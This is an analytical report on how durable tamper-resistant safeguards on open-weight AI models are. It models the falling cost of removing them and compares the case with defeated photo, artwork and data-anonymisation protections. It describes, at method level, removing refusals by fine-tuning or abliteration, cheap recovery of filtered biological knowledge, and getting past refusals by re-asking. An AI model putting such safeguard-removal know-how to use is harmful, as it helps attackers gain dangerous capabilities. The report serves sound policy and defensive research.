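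To raise L, SpecDef makes a few of the network's layers stretch their inputs more strongly, then adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay almost the same. Fine-tuning then fails because normal-sized steps overshoot and wreck the model, while smaller steps are too small to teach it anything. With the stretching increased 10,000 times, Rosati and colleagues found that attempts to restore biology knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter model broke it within about 13 steps on average, at every learning rate they tried. Applying the defence to a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

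The same paper then proves that an informed attacker can undo it. The attacker can reduce the largest stretching factor from M to M^(1/k) by making the model at most about k times larger, where k is now a whole number the attacker chooses. Suppose M is 10,000 and fine-tuning works normally once the factor falls to 10. The attacker needs k = 4, because 10,000^(1/4) is 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs only k = 8.

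With SpecDef, the defender has to square the protection to double the attacker's work, whereas adding one bit to a symmetric encryption key doubles the number of keys to search and requires almost no extra computation from the key's owner. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers every method that works by raising curvature through the weights, so a better version of SpecDef would have the same problem. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the team had enough computing power to demonstrate the attack only with a single altered layer. They conclude that a secure method would have to do something other than slow the learning down.

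No published safeguard appears to provide that alternative. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that research into mathematically verifiable safety limits is promising, but that nobody has demonstrated such limits on a frontier model. They also cite unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Qi and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, modeled on safe ratings. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A safeguard could similarly be labeled with the attacks it resisted and for how many steps. Fifteen minutes is useful to a shop because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar finishes, but nobody will interrupt a person working on a downloaded model. A developer could therefore use such a label to estimate how much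 work an attack would take, but not how many years the safeguard would last.

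## What happened to other protections that could not be changed after publication?

Tamper-resistant safeguards for language models date only from 2024, so it isn't yet known how well they withstand many years of new methods when nobody can update them. Protections for photographs, artwork and anonymised data have longer records. In all three cases, researchers got past a protection that its owner could no longer change, often with methods that already existed when the item was published. Better protections came later for photographs and artwork, but they didn't protect the copies that other people already had.

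### How altered photographs fool face recognition

Companies such as Clearview AI collect photographs from the internet to build systems that identify people by their faces. Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago reported in *Fawkes* (2020) that Clearview had gathered more than 3 billion pictures. They developed the Fawkes program, which is free and lets people post photographs without helping such systems.

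A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. To identify someone in a new picture, the system can look for the stored picture with the closest features. Fawkes makes small changes to a user's photographs so that their features resemble another person's. For each photograph x, it searches for the change δ that makes this distance as small as possible:

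Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the model that calculates the features, x_T is a photograph of someone who looks very different from the user, and x ⊕ δ is the user's altered photograph. The limit ρ keeps the change too small for people to notice. A company that collects the altered photographs stores the wrong features under the user's name. When a street camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the user, the system finds no close match under that name and picks somebody else.

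Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. LowKey, a web tool from January 2021, works on the same principle but calculates its changes against several recognition models, in the hope that the changes will also fool other models. *LowKey* (2021) warns that the tool does not always work and that a system designed to get around it might succeed.

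### The advantage of acting second

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. A user has to choose the alteration before posting a photograph and can't change it on copies that others have collected. The company chooses its training method afterwards and can switch whenever a better one appears, even if it doesn't know that the tool exists.

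They described this as a game played in rounds. In each round the user posts more altered photographs, and the company can train on everything it has collected so far. Suppose a recognition model released in 2025 defeats every alteration in use before then. The company can run it on its older photographs and ignore the newer ones. A stronger alteration in 2026 won't help the user, because faces change slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

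The team tested the argument on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered all of one celebrity's training pictures, then tested whether the system could identify that person in unaltered pictures. They repeated this for 20 people and averaged the results. An older recognition model failed on 55% to 77% of the pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had used no protection.

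The researchers then ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to ignore the changes. This removed the protection, and the error rate fell to 5–8% for both protected and unprotected people, according to *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work in ICLR Blogposts.

Switching to another recognition model also worked. In an example that accompanies the team's code, *FaceCure*, Fawkes hid one actor from the model it was designed to fool in every picture, but it didn't hide him from a model called MagFace in any. LowKey hid him from MagFace in every picture, but it hid him from a system based on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, in only 24%. Across all 20 people, the team's best CLIP system failed on 16% of pictures protected with LowKey, about twice its error rate on unprotected ones.

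Updating Fawkes didn't restore the lost protection. The stronger version from April 2021 could completely fool one model when all of a person's pictures used it. When half the pictures had the original alteration instead, the same model made errors only 6% of the time, because the old pictures were enough to identify the person.

### Did the attackers need to wait?

Given the dates, these results are weaker evidence that waiting helps than they first appear. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes it defeated. OpenAI released CLIP the same month LowKey appeared. The original Fawkes had little effect on models other than the one it targeted, and some of those models dated from 2018. A company could therefore have defeated these tools mostly by trying other existing models, much as outside researchers broke language-model safeguards with known attacks.

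Radiya-Dixit and colleagues isolated the effect of time more clearly in another test. They altered ordinary pictures of objects to fool four image-recognition models from around 2015, then showed the pictures to later models that nobody had trained to resist them. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. The alterations cut the four original models' accuracy from 93% to zero. On the same altered pictures, a model from December 2015 scored 36%, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Progress was uneven, but later models were generally much harder to fool.

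The face-recognition tests had limits. They used tidy collections of celebrity photographs, but a real system may have to find one person among millions. On the other hand, the team counted only the system's first guess, while police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

Fawkes's developers expected countermeasures. One of them, Ben Zhao, told UChicago CS that such tools would still matter in the long run, and the team hoped to make unauthorised recognition more expensive. In early 2021 they reported signs that Microsoft's service had adapted to Fawkes, and they updated the program. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times by May 2022, when it was last updated. It was still available in early 2026, but BGR could not say how well it worked against current systems.

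### Artwork altered to resist imitation

Someone who has a few pictures by an artist can fine-tune an image generator to imitate the artist's style. Glaze, another free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to artwork so that a generator learns a different style. For example, a charcoal portrait might look like an abstract painting to the model. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth work in similar ways.

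In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested all three protections on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They treated 18 protected pictures by each artist with ordinary image-processing tools, then fine-tuned a generator on them. For comparison, they trained another copy on unprotected pictures. Five people then compared each pair of generated images and chose the one with better quality or a closer match to the artist's style. They would choose the image from protected art half the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

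With the most effective treatment, raters chose the image made from protected art more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the art. When the team kept the best result from four methods, the images from protected art did better than the comparison images, although the comparison images came from only one method. The treatment worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the generator's earlier training on famous painters' work does not explain the result.

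Glaze lost much of its effect even when nobody tried to remove it. Switching to a standard fine-tuning program alone raised the figure to 30%, compared with the 10% at most implied by Glaze's own tests, which used a different program. Hönig and colleagues say that their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the protections. The judges were paid online workers, not artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. Protection also varied widely between artists, and none of the tools let artists check how well a picture was protected.

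Hönig and colleagues told the developers before publishing, and Glaze 2.1 added defences against the researchers' methods. The update could not protect pictures that people had already downloaded. The developers had kept the program's code private, but this did not prevent the attack, because the researchers needed only the finished program that any artist could use.

Glaze's developers confirmed that the main attack substantially weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They said the attack also often damaged the pictures, particularly faces and textured work. They disagreed mainly about whether imperfect protection is worth having. They compared Glaze to antivirus software, which is useful even though no version works forever, and said artists would protect their pictures again as the tool improved.

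That comparison is only partly right. An antivirus update protects the computer that already has the software, but a new version of Glaze can't protect a picture that a forger has already downloaded. The developers acknowledge this elsewhere, calling Glaze "not a permanent solution" and warning that a future algorithm could expose art that artists had already protected. They hope to give artists some protection while laws and regulations catch up. That is a reasonable aim, provided that believing their work is safe doesn't lead artists to publish what they would otherwise have kept offline.

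Newer attacks have needed less knowledge of the particular picture. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a system that learned from publicly available examples how to detect and remove protective changes. They tested it on Nightshade, a related tool meant to disrupt the training of image generators. According to the University of Cambridge, the system identified Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page.

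*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that attackers can remove protections with general image-editing models and don't need a specialised system. It also observes that the defender "has only one chance to protect the images". If so, ordinary progress in image editing will keep making it easier to remove protections from old pictures, even if nobody sets out to attack them.

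### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with their names removed. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the data.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an outsider needed to know very little about a person to identify their record. The method compared a few known facts with every record, gave more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the second best. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

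Narayanan and Shmatikov then looked for names on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people review films publicly. The site's rules limited them to a few dozen users, and they found two strong matches. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 above for the other, while the gap was no more than two for nearly all the remaining users. The researchers could not confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could have identified this way.

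The attack used existing computers and did not need information that appeared years later. One of the two matches relied mainly on the dates of the ratings. The Netflix data ended in December 2005, so the IMDb entries that identified the person were probably online before Netflix published anything.

Waiting could still help an observer, because people keep posting about films. Narayanan and Shmatikov also warned that once a subscriber's record has been identified, an observer can use the old ratings to connect that person to a new account under a false name if the account mentions some of the same films.

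### What decided each case

| | Altered photographs | Altered artwork | Netflix ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender could still improve | Photographs not yet posted | Pictures not yet copied | Future datasets |
| What waiting cost an attacker | Almost nothing, because companies were already storing the photographs | Almost nothing beyond storing a few pictures | Almost nothing, because the dataset was public |
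| How long the item stayed useful | Many years, because faces change slowly | As long as people wanted the artist's style | As long as the ratings could embarrass or identify someone |
| What the published item still contained | The whole face | The whole style | Every published rating, but no names |

Released weights meet the condition in the top row, since a developer can improve only its next model. But a better safeguard is still more useful than a better version of Fawkes. An old photograph shows the same face as a new one, so it can be used to defeat the protection on both. Breaking an old model's safeguard gives an attacker only that model's capabilities and doesn't automatically expose a more capable successor.

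Someone who wants to attack a model can wait just as easily, and can also benefit from work that has nothing to do with safeguards. Researchers built MagFace to recognise faces more accurately, and it happened to defeat Fawkes. Fine-tuning software made for honest users similarly helped researchers defeat TAR.

It is less clear that model weights keep their value. A person can't replace their face, but a newer model may make an old one obsolete, even for an attacker.

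The contents of a published item matter as much as its age. Fawkes can't remove the face from a photograph, because the user's friends still have to recognise it. Glaze has to leave the style visible for the same reason. Refusal training and much of today's unlearning also hide something that is still in the model's weights.

Data filtering is more like the Netflix release. Netflix removed the names, but the researchers found two likely names on a public website. Filtering leaves material out of the training data that an attacker may be able to find elsewhere, such as the viral proteins missing from some biological models.

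Developers also have an advantage over the users of Fawkes and Glaze, because they have the complete model and can attack it as hard as they like before release, though only with the methods available at the time. Someone posting a photograph can't test it against a company's private recognition system, and an artist can't tell how well a picture will resist imitation.

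## How fast does the cost of removing a safeguard fall?

Attacks on stored weights get cheaper every year because computing does. Better hardware alone cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and better algorithms may cut it much faster. At those rates, a safeguard that has to stop an attacker with a $10,000 budget until three years after release must cost between $27,000 and several million dollars to remove on the day of release. One estimate puts the cost of undoing data filtering, among the most durable safeguards tested so far, at about $200.

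### A budget and a rate of decline

The $200 estimate comes from *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about open models and biological weapons. The post probably dates from after March 2026, because it refers readers to a primer by the author's colleague Sophie, apparently Sophie Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem*.

The post also sets out a simple cost model. Suppose a safeguard costs C dollars to break on the day of release, and this cost falls by a factor of r every year. After s years, breaking it costs C / r^s. To stay above an attacker's budget B for that long, the safeguard needs

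C ≥ B × r^s

The author takes two rates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. Multiplying the two gives a fall in the cost of that performance by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

If only hardware improves, the cost of breaking a safeguard falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, over three years. A safeguard that must still cost $10,000 to break three years after release must therefore cost about $27,000 to break at release. At the combined rate, the factor is 4.2³, or about 74, so the safeguard must cost about $740,000 to break at release, which the post rounds to $700,000.

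The $200 is the author's estimate of the cost of fine-tuning a filtered model for 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Undoing filtering would have to cost about 137 times as much to meet the lower requirement, and about 3,700 times as much to meet the higher one. The author hopes for another advance as large as filtering, which the post describes as multiple orders of magnitude better than what came before. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that it was more than ten times better. A 3,700-fold improvement would take between three and four tenfold advances in a row.

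Solving the same formula for time gives s = ln(C/B) / ln(r). A safeguard that costs ten times as much to break therefore lasts 6.8 years longer at the slower rate, but only 1.6 years longer at the faster one.

### Is $200 the right starting point?

The filtered models withstood the attack that the author priced at $200, so that figure is a minimum for that kind of attack. The author also cautions that the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and that a safeguard does not break at a single moment. Recovering enough capability to help with a real weapon could cost much more.

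But an attacker will look for the cheapest method that works, and later results suggest that this costs far less than $200. In February 2026 tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a filtered model passed their threshold after an average of 126 steps. At two cents a step, the rate implied by the post's estimate, that attack would cost about $2.50, although the two teams' steps may have differed in size.

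Filtering training data also did badly in a biological model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which learns patterns in DNA, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Evo 2's developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, the excluded capability came back after 50 fine-tuning steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. An H100 typically costs a few dollars an hour to rent.

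An attacker with $10,000 could already afford any of these attacks, so how fast costs fall hardly matters for filtered models of this size.

### Do larger models cost more to attack?

The most capable open models are about a hundred times larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. The author of the post assumes that the cost of an attack follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

C₀ is the cost of attacking a model with N₀ parameters, here 7 billion, and N is the number of parameters in the larger model. A model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

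The table gives the smallest k that would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years. It uses the author's assumptions with the unrounded multipliers.

| Cost to break at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, hardware only | 70 billion, hardware and algorithms | 700 billion, hardware only | 700 billion, hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| $1,000 | 1.44 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
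| $10,000 | 0.44 | 1.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

The compute needed per token of fine-tuning grows roughly in proportion to model size. k is therefore about 1 if an attack needs the same number of tokens at every size, and exceeds 1 only if larger models need more. The author suspects that they need fewer, because larger models learn more from each example and may reconstruct missing material from related knowledge.

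The author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size, though a group was working on them for protein models. Rathi and Radford had published some in January 2026, for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. As a share of pretraining compute, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the excluded medical knowledge. An attack on a larger model can still cost more in dollars, because developers usually train larger models on more text, so pretraining compute grows roughly with the square of model size. Rathi and Radford also found that the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with size, to as much as tenfold in their largest model.

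Glarou and Jaggi's November 2026 figures are detailed enough to estimate k. They cover four model sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Undoing filtering took 130,000 tokens of medical text in the smallest model and 100,000 in the largest. The largest model has 9.1 times as many parameters, so attacking it takes about 7 times as much compute, which gives a k of about 0.88. When filtering is followed by a standard unlearning method, k is about 0.94.

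The paper's own method, suppression during pretraining, did much better. The attack needed 390,000 tokens in the smallest model and 2.09 million in the largest. Its cost rose about 49-fold between the two, which gives a k of about 1.76. According to the table, that k would be almost enough for a 700-billion-parameter model at the combined rate, even with a starting cost of $200.

That k comes from only four models, and the increase was uneven. Between neighbouring sizes, k was about 1.3, then 2.4, then 1.4. Glarou and Jaggi also used a gentler setting for the largest model than for the others, and trained only one model of each kind at each size. They say their results don't establish the same trend for larger models or for genuinely hazardous subjects.

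The starting cost is also tiny. At the price per token implied by the post, fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would cost about 21 cents. If k stayed at 1.76 up to 700 billion parameters, the attack would cost about $20,000. Hardware progress alone would bring that below $10,000 in about two years, and the combined rate would do it in six months. This extrapolation is to a model 680 times larger than any tested, so it mainly illustrates that a high k cannot make up for a very low starting cost.

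The value of k also need not be the same for every safeguard. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured a related cost in a preregistered analysis: the cost of training small text classifiers to withstand attacks. In its main case study, the exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 whichever model size the researchers left out. When they trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, none reached the target at any cost they measured, so they could not estimate an exponent. They conclude that the exponent depends on the method as well as the risk. The difference between filtering and suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's results supports this.

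### The ceiling set by retraining

An attacker has no reason to spend more on breaking a safeguard than it would cost to train an equally capable model without one. According to the post, this sets a ceiling on tamper resistance, and the real limit may be much lower. An attacker who fine-tunes needs only the material relevant to the intended misuse, whereas training from scratch covers a great deal more.

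For a small model, even the ceiling may be too low. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 300 million. If that attack cost $200, training the whole model at the same price per token would cost about $370,000, half the $740,000 that a three-year barrier requires at the combined rate. Even a perfect safeguard on such a model would stop an attacker with $10,000 for only about two and a half years.

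The post's example is the full version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated $10 million to train. Researchers used it in 2025 to design a virus that infects bacteria, then made the virus in a laboratory. The author calculates that, at the combined rate, training such a model would cost less than $100,000 after about 4 years and less than $10,000 after about 6.

The formula gives shorter times than the author's 4 and 6 years. The cost must fall 100-fold to reach $100,000, which takes ln(100) / ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years, and 1,000-fold to reach $10,000, which takes about 4.8 years. Rounding up to whole years would explain the 4 but not the 6, because the cost would be about $7,700 after five years. With hardware progress alone, the cost would reach $100,000 only after 13.7 years, which agrees with the post's "over a decade".

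Time spent developing a safeguard uses up part of this period. Suppose researchers need two years to perfect one for Evo 2, and it must then stop an attacker with $10,000 for three more years. Breaking the safeguard must still cost at least $10,000 five years from now, so it would have to cost about $13 million at today's prices. That is more than Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard could achieve it.

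Models that cost more to train have a higher ceiling on the cost of removing a safeguard, but each tenfold increase in training cost adds only 1.6 years of protection at the combined rate. A perfect safeguard on a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to train could stop an attacker with $10,000 for about 8 years.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold rate for algorithms may be too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put it at about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on the amount of computing used in training, F:

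capability = a × ln(F) + b

Here a measures how much additional computing raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of a, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

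The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. The first two Llama families give annual rates of 5x and 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

These rates measure computing, not dollars, so the table multiplies each by 1.4 for cheaper hardware.

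| Algorithmic progress a year | Combined rate, r | Cost at release to stay above $10,000 for 3 years | Retraining Evo 2 falls to $100,000 | Retraining Evo 2 falls to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 | $27,000 | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 3-fold (the post) | 4.2 | $740,000 | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold (central estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 8.4 | $5.9 million | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
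| 50-fold (highest estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 70 | $3.4 billion | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The central estimate raises the requirement eightfold, to more than half of Evo 2's training cost. Ho and colleagues made a separate estimate from the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable overall. That gave a ninefold rate, at which the requirement would be about $20 million, twice Evo 2's training cost.

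The highest requirement is about 125,000 times the lowest because any error in the annual rate compounds over three years. The $3.4 billion figure is a poor basis for planning because it assumes that an extreme rate from one family of models holds for all three years. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, and say they lack the data to test this.

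### Does better pretraining make tampering cheaper?

The combined rate measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to train a new model to a given standard, not to tamper with an old one. Cheaper hardware helps with both, but many improvements in pretraining come from better network designs or training data, and an attacker can't redesign a trained network. Better fine-tuning methods and better ways of choosing examples would carry over. No source here measures how fast these reduce the cost of tampering, so the true rate for an archived model could be close to 1.4.

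Even then, cheaper retraining would eventually limit the protection. Consider a hypothetical safeguard on Evo 2 that costs $1 million to break, where this cost falls only with hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Retraining starts at $10 million, but its cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. After about 2.1 years both would cost roughly $490,000, and from then on retraining would be cheaper. An attacker with $10,000 would have to wait 13.7 years to break the safeguard but only 4.8 years to train an equivalent model.

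In that case the attacker would no longer need the stored copy. Someone who has recorded encrypted traffic still needs the recording, because no amount of computing can recreate a message from scratch.

However, Ho and colleagues' capability score averages many tests, so a new model with the same score as Evo 2 or a language model might know less about the dangerous subject. An attacker who retrains also has to assemble a full training dataset and run a much larger project. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the output of stronger models (distillation), and an attacker who used this technique might need less computing than their estimate implies.

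### New methods arrive in jumps

The cost can also fall suddenly, which a smooth annual rate doesn't show. The 126-step attack on filtering came in February 2026, six months after *Deep Ignorance*. The cost fell from $200 to about $2.50, an 80-fold drop that would take three years at a steady 4.2-fold a year and 13 years with hardware progress alone. Some of the drop reflects differences between the two tests, and the attack relied on known methods. But if a developer had priced the safeguard at $200 in August and projected the cost forward, their estimate for February would have been far too high.

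Other discoveries make less difference. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of a filtered model's weights, which took almost no compute. This reduced the median number of steps needed to reach 60% on practised questions by only a sixth, from 150 to 125.

Even small savings like this one affect C in the cost model, which should be the cost of the cheapest attack anyone can find. A developer can only estimate C from the attacks people have tried so far.

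General progress in AI has been uneven too. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their detection method often raised false alarms in simulated data, so they treat this result as a reason to investigate further. The post's author also expects algorithmic progress to come in jumps, and left a larger-than-usual jump out of the calculation to keep the results from being too pessimistic.

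A jump could also favour defenders. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression had a 20-fold advantage over filtering, which would give defenders about two more years at the combined rate, though not for copies already in storage.

### What else an attacker has to pay for

Computing is only one of an attacker's expenses, and the others may not get cheaper at the same rate. If assembling the missing data and other fixed work cost D dollars, the total after s years is

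D + C / r^s

Cheaper computing lowers only the second term. Suppose an attacker had to spend $200,000 on data, roughly what WMDP cost its makers, and $200 on computing. After three years at the combined rate, the total would have fallen by less than $200. Raising the computing cost of removing a safeguard tenfold would do little to stop this attacker, but keeping the data hard to obtain could help a lot.

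For biological models, D can be close to zero, because the missing sequences may be in a public database, as they were for Maiwald and colleagues. AI agents may also supply much of the engineering skill that tampering requires. Computing would then be the main cost left, according to the post.

An attacker who wants a biological weapon must still make it. The author points out that laboratory work may exclude more people with small budgets than computing costs do, and that anyone who can afford the laboratory may not be put off by another $10,000. That extra cost would therefore matter most for people who have access to a laboratory but little money of their own, and for misuse that needs no laboratory, such as writing malware.

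## Does an archived model keep its value until an attack arrives?

An archived model usually loses its value before an attack arrives. The Soviet cables decrypted in the Venona project were still worth reading years later because they referred to spies who had not been caught. A model, however, is valuable mostly for its abilities, and newer models with the same abilities appear within months. Anyone who can break an old model's safeguard will normally do better with a newer model. The old model keeps its value only if it has a harmful ability that would be harder to get elsewhere.

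### How quickly newer models catch up

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. For example, the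 Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The lag is similar for hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. But it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months on a separate index of cyber skills, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

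The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. But even an eight-month lag is short compared with a wait of several years.

An attacker with an old open model would compare it with newer open models, which arrive quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Alibaba had released an open model that scored 145.8 the month before, and Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b within nine months of the OpenAI model's release.

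The safeguards on newer models also give attackers little reason to go back to old ones. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the safeguards on Moonshot's next model did not block hacking tasks either.

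Newer models can also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less, so even an attacker with modest hardware can replace an old model fairly soon.

### Harms that need only a fixed level of ability

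A copied model doesn't get worse with age. If it can help with a dangerous task today, it will be able to give the same help in 2036, even if newer models are far more capable by then.

Whether that help still leads to harm depends on the target. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the browser's developers had published the fixes but before they had delivered them to users. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A stored copy will keep this skill, but Firefox's developers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Defenders can also use stronger models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI treats the lag between open and closed models as time for this kind of preparation. An attacker who waits five years to unlock a hacking model gives defenders five more years to prepare. The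 model would remain most useful against old equipment that nobody updates.

A model's knowledge of biological weapons probably loses value more slowly than its knowledge of software flaws. Security updates can fix a flaw, whereas the expertise needed to make a known pathogen may stay much the same for decades. Better screening of DNA orders could still make an attack harder to carry out, and vaccines could make it less harmful.

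A model from 2026 that is good enough for some harmful purpose will still be good enough in 2031, but so will most leading models released that year. An attacker therefore needs the old model only if something prevents them from using the newer ones.

### Larger models have more to unlock

The abilities that a safeguard hides depend partly on the model's size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after removing their safeguards, using fine-tuning or abliteration to remove refusals. The models came from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families and had between 500 million and 405 billion parameters.

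No public test measures how well a model would help with a real biological weapon, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. The team therefore combined two safer measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions, which are themselves harmless, that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it tries to answer. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after safeguards are removed.

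In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise by about 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) in the smallest and about 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) in the largest. This increase grows with model size because larger models answer more questions correctly, even if all the models refuse equally often. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

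These products probably understate the difference. The smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect little knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

For most of the original models, the product stayed below 0.05 at every size. A developer that tests models only with their safeguards in place could therefore conclude that large models are no more dangerous than small ones. Someone choosing which models to archive has reason to prefer the largest.

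Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule. They did not test safeguards designed to resist tampering, and a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. They also compared models by size, not date. A large model from 2024 may contain more hidden knowledge than a small one from the same year and still contain less knowledge than a small one from 2028.

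### More capability from the same weights

An old model can also become more capable than it was at release, because people find better ways to use and train it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements, including better prompts and tool use. Most of them raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

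Those models are long out of date, but GLM-5.3 is a recent example. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model, and every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The table gives some of Z.ai's own results.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
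| CyberGym | Finding software vulnerabilities (% of tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
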